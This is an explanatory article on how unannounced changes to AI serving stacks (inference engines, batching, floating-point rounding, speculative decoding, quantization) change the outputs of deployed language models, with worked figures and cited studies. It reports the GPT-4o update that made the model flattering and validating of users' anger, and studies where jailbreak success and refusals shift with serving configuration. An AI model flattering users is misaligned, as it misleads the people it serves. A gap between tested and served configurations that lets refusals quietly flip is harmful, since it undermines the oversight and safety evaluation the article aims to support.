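# How unannounced changes to AI serving systems alter the behaviour of deployed models

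## How a hosted model is served, and what its name leaves open

A hosted AI model is a large language model that a company runs in a data centre and that people use over the internet, either inside a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Users send requests to an address and specify a model by name. The address and name together make up an *endpoint*, and the provider chooses what runs behind it. This includes the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produced, and the *serving stack*, which is everything else between a request and its answer: the inference engine (the program that runs the model), the kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic on the chip), number formats, caches, samplers, hardware and routing. A *serving configuration* is one particular setting of the stack, together with the weights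 it runs.

A hosted model's name does not fully specify its configuration. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that providers update the layers behind a public name on their own schedules and often leave the name unchanged. They treat most of these updates as routine maintenance, with no intent to deceive. But maintenance can change the model's answers, and a user who sees only the name has no direct way to tell that the configuration has changed.

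### The path of a request

A request sent to an endpoint first reaches a router, which picks a server. The servers can use different hardware. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). A provider can shift traffic between types of hardware at any time.

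The server then wraps the question in a template that marks who is speaking, and splits the text into tokens, which are numbered words or word fragments. Training fixes the vocabulary, but the serving software determines the template and any extra marker tokens, and these can affect accuracy. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same open-weight models and prompts on the same GPU under five inference engines, and compared each engine with a reference implementation. One engine, Ollama, added an extra start-of-text token before the prompt even when set to use raw input. Removing that token raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, by 8.34 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

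The next step is *prefill*, a single pass over all the prompt's tokens. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a matrix X, whose rows are the vectors for the prompt's tokens, and computes keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V, where W_K and W_V are part of the weights. The engine stores the keys and values in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token. It can also keep them for other requests that begin with the same text, which is called prefix caching. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on cache storage, puts the saving at up to about 90% of the cost per token when a prompt matches. For this step, the provider chooses how long to keep cached prompts, how to arrange the cache in memory, what format the engine stores its numbers in, and whether to split a long prompt into chunks and work on other requests in between.

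The model generates its answer one token at a time, in the phase called *decode*. At each step, a layer computes a query vector q for the newest token, compares it with every stored key, and takes a weighted average of the stored values, softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V. Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The layer also adds the new token's key and value to the cache. After the last layer, the model produces *logits*, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3). A different kernel, chip or number format can change these scores slightly even when the model's weights stay the same.

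*Sampling* chooses the next token from the scores. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z is the logit and T the temperature. The logarithms of these probabilities are the *logprobs* that some APIs return. A low temperature favours the leading token, and at temperature zero the engine always takes it. Samplers can also discard unlikely tokens or penalise repetition. Ollama penalises repetition by default, with a factor of 1.1. In the usual scheme, the sampler divides a positive logit by that factor if the token has already appeared. If a repeated token has a logit of 10.0 and the best new one has 9.5, the penalty cuts the first to about 9.09, and the new token ranks higher. This harms worked mathematics, which has to repeat numbers and symbols. When Pape and colleagues set the penalty to 1.0, a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model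 with 7 billion parameters gained 11.67 points on GSM8K. They also found that engines break ties differently. Given two identical top logits, the PyTorch library takes the token with the lower number, while a parallel kernel in the engine LMDeploy picks arbitrarily.

Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one early difference can change the rest of an answer. The engine turns the tokens back into text and streams it to the user.

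A GPU working on one conversation would spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, so engines process many users' requests together, in a *batch*. Under continuous batching, which *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes, a request leaves the batch as soon as it is complete, and a waiting one can enter at the next step. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on emulating such engines, notes that the shape of the batch therefore changes at every iteration. The provider sets the limits on batch size and the rules for admitting requests, but the rest depends on what other users are sending at the time. Because the chip rounds its arithmetic, the other requests in a batch can change a user's answer.

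### What counts as a silent change

A *silent change* is a change that a provider makes to the serving configuration, without a new version name or notice to users, and that can alter the model's outputs. In the cases covered here, the provider does not retrain the model, though it may store the same trained weights in fewer bits.

A change counts as announced even if the announcement gives few details. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI told API customers in its *Changelog* (2026) that it had optimised its inference stack, that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster, and that the weights were unchanged. The entry did not list which parts of the stack had changed. In davidbarker's forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, one user suspected that OpenAI had merely made the model reason less. A commenter writing for OpenAI replied that the time per token had fallen and that quality was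 the same. Lower reasoning effort would shorten the hidden reasoning before an answer, whereas a faster kernel would produce the same reasoning sooner.

Users also blame the serving stack when a provider releases new weights under an old name. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had changed the model's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's manner after it has learned from raw text. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollout in ChatGPT began on 24 April and finished the next day, and the model became noticeably more flattering and more likely to validate doubts and anger. OpenAI patched the system prompt (the standing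 instructions placed before the user's text) late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the earlier version on Monday. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had used the old model, the new one, the new one with a changed system prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. To users, this looks just like an unannounced serving change, but the cause was in training, so checking kernels or number formats would not have found it.

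Changes to the product around the model cause the same confusion. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about the company's coding tool to settings and software outside the inference layer. Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the interface look frozen, and later added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. When it ran a broader set of tests afterwards, that line lowered the score on one of them by 3%. Anthropic reversed both decisions. Neither change affected developers who called the API directly with their own instructions and settings.

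### Exact methods, approximations and bugs

Engineers expect some serving changes to alter a model's outputs and others, which are *exact in theory*, to leave them unchanged. PagedAttention, for example, splits the KV cache into blocks and spreads them across GPU memory, as an operating system does with pages, to waste less space. This changes where the numbers are stored, but not the numbers themselves or the attention formula. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the method and the vLLM engine, reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems with no effect on accuracy. Prefix caching and continuous batching are also exact in theory.

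The qualification "in theory" is needed because computers round intermediate results, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. When Pape and colleagues turned off prefix caching in Ollama, the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, rose by 3.54 points, or seven questions net. In another engine, llama.cpp, the same change lowered its score by one question. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, roughly as one would expect from rounding noise that occasionally changes a close decision.

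In a *knowing approximation*, engineers accept some error to save memory or gain speed. Quantization, the most common, stores or computes numbers with fewer bits. For the KV cache, *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) also describes pruning, which discards tokens that look unimportant, and merging, which combines similar tokens into one entry. Pruning carries a particular risk because the engine cannot recover a discarded token that turns out to matter later in the conversation. Engineers can use any of these methods without involving the people who trained the model. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) covers only cache methods that need neither retraining nor a change of architecture, and it describes serving finished models this way as common practice.

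*Bugs* are unintended changes. A provider cannot announce a bug it has not found, so a new one is always silent at first. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered complaints about Claude 3 by saying that the model file never changed and that every server ran exactly the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). That was a fair reply to a suspicion about the weights, but it could not cover later changes to the serving stack. In September 2025, when Claude ran on three hardware platforms, Anthropic attributed new complaints to a routing error, a misconfiguration and a compiler fault. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the matter as resolved on 17 September. Repairs also alter behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small fault in GPT-5.4's image encoder, kept the same model name, and told customers that some image tasks might improve.

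Engine defaults such as Ollama's repetition penalty do not fit this scheme well. Someone chose the value deliberately, so it is not a bug in the engine. But an operator who moves a model to that engine without knowing about the penalty accidentally changes the model's behaviour, and the effect on that operator's users is much the same as a bug's.

### Why providers make such changes

Much of the pressure comes from memory. The KV cache grows with every token of every open conversation, and each decode step has to read it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the general rule: multiply the number of layers by the number of key-value heads in each (parallel sets of keys and values), the length of each vector and the bytes per number, then double the result, because the cache holds both keys and values. Llama 3 8B, whose dimensions gangmuk (2025) lists in *Memory bandwidth and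 latency for KV load*, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number the cache needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB, for each token. The later Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions and accepts 131,072 tokens, so one conversation of full length takes 16 GiB. That is about as much as the model's weights, which are 8 billion numbers of 2 bytes each. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves it to 8 GiB, apart from a small overhead for scale factors. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, 16-bit weights leave room for three such conversations with a 16-bit cache and seven with an 8-bit one, before any allowance for working space. The engine also has half as many bytes to read at each step.

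Newer architectures need less cache memory per token. According to Raschka's figures, DeepSeek V3 needs 68.6 KiB per token, while the growing part of DeepSeek V4-Pro's cache needs only about 9.6 KiB. Even at that rate, a million-token conversation would fill about 9 GiB, and a provider with an older model cannot adopt a new architecture without training again. It can immediately change the number format, caching policy, batch size and hardware. GPU costs and user complaints about slow replies both give providers reasons to make such changes.

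### The configuration tested and the configuration served

In safety work, it can be unclear what a model's name refers to. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a statement such as "this model refuses requests for help with weapons" claims both that some configuration passed the test and that people who later use the model under that name reach the same configuration. Careful testing can establish only the first claim. For instance, an outside auditor may examine a model before release, and the provider may then move it to cheaper settings once millions of people are using it. Even a *pinned snapshot*, a dated model name that the provider presents as a fixed version, does not necessarily keep the serving stack unchanged.

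Pape and colleagues give some evidence that the gap can matter. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests used to test how reliably a model refuses, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending only on the engine. This figure comes from one small open-weight model on self-hosted engines, so it would be rash to apply it to a large commercial service. It is also unclear how much of the variation came from rounding. Their detailed search for causes used mathematics and science questions. The largest effects there came from added tokens and default penalties, which an operator can find and correct.

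## When batching, kernels and speculative decoding change outputs

Batching, prefix caching, faster kernels and the standard form of speculative decoding are exact in theory, but in practice they can change a model's outputs. The cause is sometimes rounding and sometimes a default setting or bug that the operator has not noticed. Rounding usually moves test scores a little, in no consistent direction, while a bad default can lower them by ten points or more.

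### Why the order of addition matters

Computers hold most fractional numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, after rounding. So

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

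The 16-bit formats common in serving are coarser. For example, bfloat16 has 8 significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125.

A model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU can compute such a sum on one core, or split it among several cores and add their subtotals. For example, the exact sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 is 2, but one core adding them from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gets 1. If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, the subtotals round to 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, so the total is 0.

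*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains that batch size often determines how the GPU divides the work. When a batch has many rows, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores. Attention kernels split the stored keys and values in the same way. With 1,000 tokens in the cache, a kernel might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and a single piece on a busy one.

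Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. But the result for the first row of a matrix changed when he multiplied that row alone instead of together with all 2,048 rows. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would therefore repeat its answers exactly. A user controls only one request in the batch, so the variation looks random to that user.

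### From a rounding error to a different answer

Small errors in the logits can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Near ties at later tokens split the answers further.

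In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) tested how batching and padding change a model's answers. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in bfloat16 on 150 mathematics and science questions, and compared its answers with those from a reference engine that handled one request and one new token at a time. Rerunning the reference on 60 of the questions gave the same answers. Putting four requests in a batch changed 69% of the answers within 128 tokens, and padding the prompt to a round length changed 68%. Wherever an answer first differed, the reference's two highest logits were at most 0.375 apart, so the top token was at most about 1.45 times as likely as the second. The two logits were that close at only 10.9% of all positions.

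Very rare flips can produce these high rates. If each token had about a 0.7% chance of flipping, 60% of 128-token answers would change. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) replayed a provider's answer on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and found that more than 98% of tokens matched. Their method feeds the provider's text back in at every step, so an early mismatch does not affect later comparisons.

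Without that correction, an answer that diverges rarely recovers. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again at six requests per second. The two sets of answers commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most had almost no consecutive matching tokens. Reasoning models are affected most because they write long chains of thought before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version could all change these models' greedy answers, and Khan and R. report that accuracy drifted by up to 9%.

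The output of a mixture-of-experts model can also depend on the batch through routing. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. If other users' tokens fill an expert, the next token has to go to another expert or skip the full one, so the choice of expert can depend on what else the server is processing, as Karvonen and colleagues note. This changes the calculation far more than rounding does. Even without a limit, rounding can change which of two nearly tied experts the router picks, just as it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

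### Making answers independent of the batch

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it adds the terms for each row in the same order regardless of batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest approach is to compile one configuration and use it for every batch size. For attention, Thinking Machines split the cached tokens into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the identical answers show that capacity limits evidently did not affect the outputs in that test.

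Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they omit optimizations that keep a GPU busy. In one test, the vLLM engine took 26 seconds by default to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Gond and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of another engine, SGLang, cut throughput by 24% to 36%. The whole batch slows down if a single request needs repeatable output. With 11 requests running, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode and 415 in its deterministic mode.

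Their alternative, LLM-42, repairs differences after they arise. It works as follows:

1. The engine generates candidate tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. A second pass of the same model replays a window of those tokens. The window always has the same size, with padding if necessary, so the kernels always add in the same order.
3. The engine keeps the candidates up to the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point, and discards the rest.
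4. It overwrites the KV cache entries for the window with those from the second pass, then continues from there.

When a user requests repeatable output, LLM-42 returns only tokens that have passed the check. Other requests skip it. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no rollback. Larger windows use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work when a token fails. LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% with 256-token windows, so it checks small windows from several requests together. It reached 911 tokens per second when one request in 11 required repeatable output. When every request did, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

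Overwriting the cache is essential. For speculative decoding, Khan and R tried a remedy that needed less computation, in which the engine redid a step one token at a time whenever the top two tokens had close scores. Answers to 58 of 100 questions still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without the remedy, because the repeated step read cache entries that carried earlier rounding differences. Rebuilding those entries before repeating the step removed every difference, but took 7.2 passes of the model per token instead of one.

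None of these methods makes different configurations give the same answers. A batch-invariant engine can still give different answers on a new GPU or after a library update. Khan and R also built a decoder in which every pass after the prompt had the same width. Its answers to all 100 questions were identical with speculation on and off, but 66 of them differed from the one-token-at-a-time reference. Repeatability does help an operator who is planning to switch configurations, because any remaining difference must come from the switch.

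### What a change of engine does to test scores

In May 2026, Pape and colleagues published a comparison of vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, on GSM8K, GPQA, SimpleQA (factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Every engine ran the same weights on the same GPU, at 16-bit precision and temperature zero. Each batch held a single request, which excluded the effects of server load.

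The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on GSM8K. The scores show where it came from:

| Software | Accuracy as run (%) | Accuracy after one correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47 | |
| vLLM | 78.32 | |
| SGLang | 78.24 | |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 78.24 without the extra start token |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 69.22 without the extra start token; 73.54 without the repetition penalty |

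Three engines were within a quarter of a point of the reference from the start. LMDeploy came within the same range once it stopped adding a start-of-text token, so nearly all of its gap came from that default. Ollama had two such defaults. When Pape and colleagues removed each one separately, the two gains added up to more than the whole gap, so the effects must overlap. These corrections leave little difference on this benchmark that rounding could explain.

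Many of the other differences were small. In seven of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, the best and worst scores were within one point, and the three Qwen models each varied by less than 0.4 points on GSM8K. The gaps on GPQA ranged from about 3.5 points (seven questions) to 8.6 points.

Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimizations to isolate the effect of rounding. Disabling prefix caching moved GSM8K scores by at most about one point. Disabling CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, moved GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points. The largest effects were 3.5-point shifts in GPQA scores, one from LMDeploy's arbitrary tie-breaking and the other from prefix caching in Ollama. Small errors built up from one layer of the model to the next, and no single layer caused the differences. None of these optimizations consistently raised or lowered scores.

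Individual answers can change even when the average score does not. For the DeepSeek model, Ollama's answers differed from the reference's on 27.37% of the GSM8K questions, more than 360 out of 1,319. Both of Ollama's defaults were active in that comparison, so the figure does not measure the effect of rounding. But even where switching off an optimization left the total score unchanged, Pape and colleagues found that some individual answers changed.

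The safety result also needs careful interpretation, because only the DeepSeek model showed the 8.9-point range in jailbreak vulnerability, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed robust on every engine. Under vLLM, attacks succeeded 51.8% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 2% of the time against Llama. A model that complies with about half of attacks probably has many prompts on which it is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, and a small change in rounding or a default setting can change the outcome on those prompts.

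### The acceptance rule in speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a cheap draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model, usually called the target, scores all of them in one pass. This saves time because the GPU reads the target's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Let p(x) be the probability that the target gives to token x at some position, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives it. The engine accepts a proposed token x with probability

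min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one, and discards the later proposals. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one more token from the target.

This rule reproduces p exactly. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), so the chance that the engine proposes and accepts x is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). The total chance of rejection is

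R = 1 − Σ min(p, q) = Σ max(p − q, 0).

After a rejection, which has probability R, the engine draws x with probability max(p(x) − q(x), 0)/R. The probability of a rejection followed by drawing x is therefore max(p(x) − q(x), 0). Adding the probability that x is proposed and accepted gives min(p(x), q(x)) + max(p(x) − q(x), 0) = p(x).

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, with p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5). The engine always accepts A, since 0.7/0.5 is more than 1. It accepts B with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. So half of all steps give an accepted A, 30% give an accepted B, and 20% end in a rejection. The positive part of p − q is (0.2, 0), so every rejection produces A. The total probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, matching the target distribution p.

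At temperature zero, the target model puts all its probability on one token, and the engine accepts a proposed token only if it matches, so speculation should not change the output. AWS describes greedy outputs as "bit-exact" in *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework*. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic. A pass that checks four proposed tokens handles five positions at once, and its kernels may add numbers in a different order from the kernels for one position. In Khan and R's test, checking four tokens at a time changed 60% of the answers, slightly fewer than batching did. This does not refute AWS's claim, because they used a GPU and AWS's documentation covers its own chips. But a promise of identical text holds only if the five-position and one-position passes round the same way.

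### Relaxed acceptance

Some speculative decoding methods accept more proposals than the exact rule allows. Suppose the engine accepts every proposed token whose probability under the target model is at least half its probability under the draft model. In the example, the target gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model gives each 0.5. The ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, so the engine accepts either token whenever the draft model proposes it, and its output follows the draft model's distribution instead of the target's. If A began a refusal and B began an answer, the share of answers would rise from 30% to 50% with the target's weights unchanged.

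*DIVERSED* (2026) restates a theorem that any rule with fewer rejections than the exact one must move the output distribution away from the target's. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) analyses a "lenience" rule that limits this shift. The rule accepts a token with probability min(1, p/(ℓq)), where p and q are the token's probabilities under the target and draft models and ℓ is between 0 and 1. When q exceeds p, the token's final probability is at most p/ℓ. With ℓ = 0.8, B in the example has a final probability of 0.375, compared with 0.3 under the exact rule.

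The same paper tested rules that accept any proposed token from a set that is plausible under the target model. Within that set, the draft model determines which token is output, much as in the two-token example. Compared with sampling from the same set by the exact method, one such rule lowered the score by 0.38 points on GSM8K but by 6.67 points on AIME, a much harder mathematics contest. An operator who tested only on easy problems would have missed the larger drop.

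Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five relaxed rules for accepting draft tokens on 12 pairs of target and draft models and six benchmarks. At the loosest settings, the engine accepted 1.34 times as many draft tokens per pass on average, but the answers were 1.54 times as long, which offset most of the gain. The median answer length rose by only 8%, so a minority of bad cases accounted for the high average length. Accuracy fell in 198 of the 300 comparisons that had an automatic score. In one of the worst, a rule cut the number of target passes to 0.44 times the number under the exact rule, but the share of programming problems solved fell from 58% to 2%. The most cautious rule lost only half a point of accuracy on average.

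Operators of standard engines are unlikely to adopt a relaxed rule by accident. Wang and colleagues had to patch vLLM 0.26.0 because it had no such rule, and according to vLLM's *rejection sampler* documentation, the code "strictly follows" the original algorithm. A provider with its own engine could use a strict or a relaxed rule, and a user who sees only the text cannot easily tell which.

### Bugs in the exact rule

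An engine can implement the acceptance test correctly and still give it the wrong probabilities. *Logits processors*, which run between the model and the sampler, adjust the scores to ban words, enforce a format, set a minimum length or add a watermark. In ordinary decoding, a processor receives the text so far. During speculation, the engine's memory also holds draft tokens that it may later reject. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for each position, the exact rule requires the processor to receive only the text up to that position and to have the same internal state as in ordinary decoding. The engine must also apply its stopping rule after every token, not once per group.

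They found violations in two widely used libraries. In llama-cpp-python, the processor that enforces a minimum length counted unverified drafts as finished text, so it could let the model stop too early. In Transformers, some processors kept state changes from drafts that the engine had since rejected. For one prompt on a small trained model, chosen after a pilot, turning speculation on changed the probability of a particular first token by at least 60 percentage points. They do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also ran their test on faults that users of an older vLLM release had already reported. These faults were in features that some operators use as safeguards, such as lists of allowed tokens, banned words and stop strings.

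Batching complicates speculative decoding because each request can accept a different number of draft tokens, so the engine has to realign positions, masks and caches. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) compared speculative output with ordinary decoding in two production engines. In vLLM 0.9.1, 96.9% of answers matched exactly for Vicuna-7B but only 65.6% for Qwen3-8B. In SGLang, the figures were 69.8% and 47.7%, and turning on its deterministic mode raised them to 85.0% and 50.6%. Rounding that this mode can remove therefore explains about half of SGLang's Vicuna mismatches and very few of its Qwen ones. The rest could come from bugs or from rounding that the mode does not control.

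Some faults are easy to notice. *CVE-2026-54234* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a bug in vLLM before version 0.24.0. Certain sets of speculative requests could make the sampler return a token outside the vocabulary, which crashed the engine. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), 37 of the 102 bugs that produced wrong tokens led to unexpected characters, often garbled text, and 20 led to meaningless output. In 17 cases, the only symptom was that the text differed from that of another engine or optimization with all randomness off.

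### Checks before a switch

Defaults caused the largest gaps between engines, so an operator should check them first. The old and new engines should receive the same token IDs for the same request, including any start token. The operator should also specify every sampling setting, even those left at their usual values. Measuring rounding differences is pointless until any extra token, even a single one, has been corrected.

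The operator next measures how much the old configuration's outputs vary on their own, by running a set of prompts through it twice under realistic load, with mixed traffic in the batches, and counting the differences. Only disagreement between the old and new configurations beyond that level is evidence that the switch changed the outputs. If both engines have a deterministic mode, comparing them in that mode removes the effect of load, but the result under real load still matters because users will get those answers.

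Comparing logits helps separate rounding from bugs. The operator feeds the same finished answers through both configurations and finds the positions where the top token differs. Rounding would flip tokens that were nearly tied, so a flip across a wide gap suggests a fault, like the compiler bug that kept some of Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely token. How wide the gap must be to suggest a fault depends on the model and number format. Khan and R used 42 prompts to set a threshold of 0.375, and none of the 309 flips on 138 other prompts had a wider gap. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that providers use a similar comparison for their own quality control, with a tolerance for harmless noise.

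Test scores should be compared question by question, as Pape and colleagues also recommend. For safety, the important cases are *refusal flips*, harmful requests that the model refuses under the old configuration and answers under the new one. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 harmful requests flip this way and 3 change from answered to refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Yet the refusal rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points, which a comparison of two averages could easily miss. The test set should include hard problems and long answers, because small differences can grow larger there.

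For speculative decoding, the operator should sample many answers with speculation on and off, with every production processor and stop rule active, and compare the two sets. Testing only at temperature zero is not enough, because two samplers can agree on the top token and still differ in their probabilities. The comparison doesn't need a special tool. A standard permutation test, which shuffles the labels "on" and "off" to see how large a difference chance would produce, caught each type of fault at least as often as the method Ding and colleagues designed. The operator must also check the logs to confirm that the engine proposed drafts during the test. Passing the test rules out only differences large enough to detect with that number of answers.

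The checks a new draft model needs depend on the acceptance rule. Under the exact rule, a poor draft model should only slow generation, apart from the effects of rounding and bugs. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) warns that speculative decoding often performs worse with other chat templates, long inputs or unfamiliar system prompts, so the operator should measure acceptance on real traffic. Under a relaxed rule, the draft model also affects which words the system produces. In Wang and colleagues' tests, relaxed rules made Llama 3.1 8B's answers 3.3 times as long on average with one draft model and 1.1 times as long with another. An operator who uses a relaxed rule should therefore test a new draft model as thoroughly as new weights.

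## How quantization and KV-cache compression change behaviour

Quantization uses fewer bits per number, and cache eviction, or pruning, discards stored tokens. Both are deliberate approximations that would change a model's outputs even if computers did exact arithmetic. Quantizing to 8 bits often barely changes average accuracy, and the same is sometimes true of 4 bits. But individual answers change, and some models start to answer harmful requests they used to refuse, while others refuse more.

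### Steps, scales and number formats

An engine can quantize a model's weights, activations and KV cache. Weights are the same for every request, so an operator can round them once and test the result before serving it. Activations, the intermediate vectors that pass between layers, depend on the request, so the engine has to round them as it runs. Rounding both weights and activations lets the chip multiply in a faster, lower-precision format. The model reads the keys and values in the KV cache to compute every later token, so a rounding error at the start of a conversation affects the rest of it.

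The simplest scheme takes the range of a set of numbers and divides it into equal steps. With b bits there are 2^b levels, so the size of a step is

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

The engine stores the index of the nearest level, and keeps s and an offset for the whole set so that it can convert back.

Quantization error depends heavily on which numbers share a scale. The keys in one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column, called a *channel*, for each dimension of the key vector. One scale can cover the whole table (per tensor), a row (per token), a column (per channel) or a block of neighbouring numbers (per group). A few channels usually have much wider ranges than the rest. If the widest channel runs from −8 to 8 and another from −0.5 to 0.5, a shared 4-bit scale has steps of 16/15, or about 1.07. In the usual scheme zero is one of the levels, so every value in the narrow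 channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, the narrow channel has steps of 1/15, or about 0.07, and no value moves by more than about 0.03. A scale per token does not solve the problem, because every row includes a value from the wide channel.

Finer scales take up more memory. For example, storing a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 values adds half a bit per value, so a 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per value.

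In floating-point formats, the step between adjacent levels doubles each time the values double, so small numbers keep fine steps even beside large ones. The 8-bit format e4m3 uses four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, while e5m2 uses five and two. The extra exponent bit gives e5m2 a wider range but leaves it less precise, with steps of 0.25 between 1 and 2, compared with 0.125 for e4m3.

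### Stable accuracy, different answers

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, served a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with vLLM and graded its answers to 3,380 questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Using an FP8 (8-bit floating-point) KV cache changed whether the answer was correct on 3.36% of the questions, and using FP8 weights did so on 3.38%. Sending the same requests in a different order did so on 1.72%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and compared with one reference run, the FP8 cache turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong.

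Rane then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels. Reordering the requests no longer changed anything, but the FP8 cache still changed 3.91% of outcomes, so the lower precision caused those changes. The model ran about 1.9 times as fast with FP8 weights and 1.5 times as fast with an FP8 cache.

A simple model explains why many changes cancel out. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers so that a system can choose between them. Let m be the gap between two scores at full precision, and suppose that quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The choice flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 16% for a gap of one σ and about 2% for a gap of two σ. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips had gaps below two σ. Close calls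 tend to be wrong about as often as right, so flips correct roughly as many errors as they introduce. In the same paper, quantizing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions as a judge but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points.

Researchers disagree about whether quantization acts like added noise. Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sixteen models and concluded that it instead shrinks the margins between options. Under either explanation, close decisions are the ones that may change.

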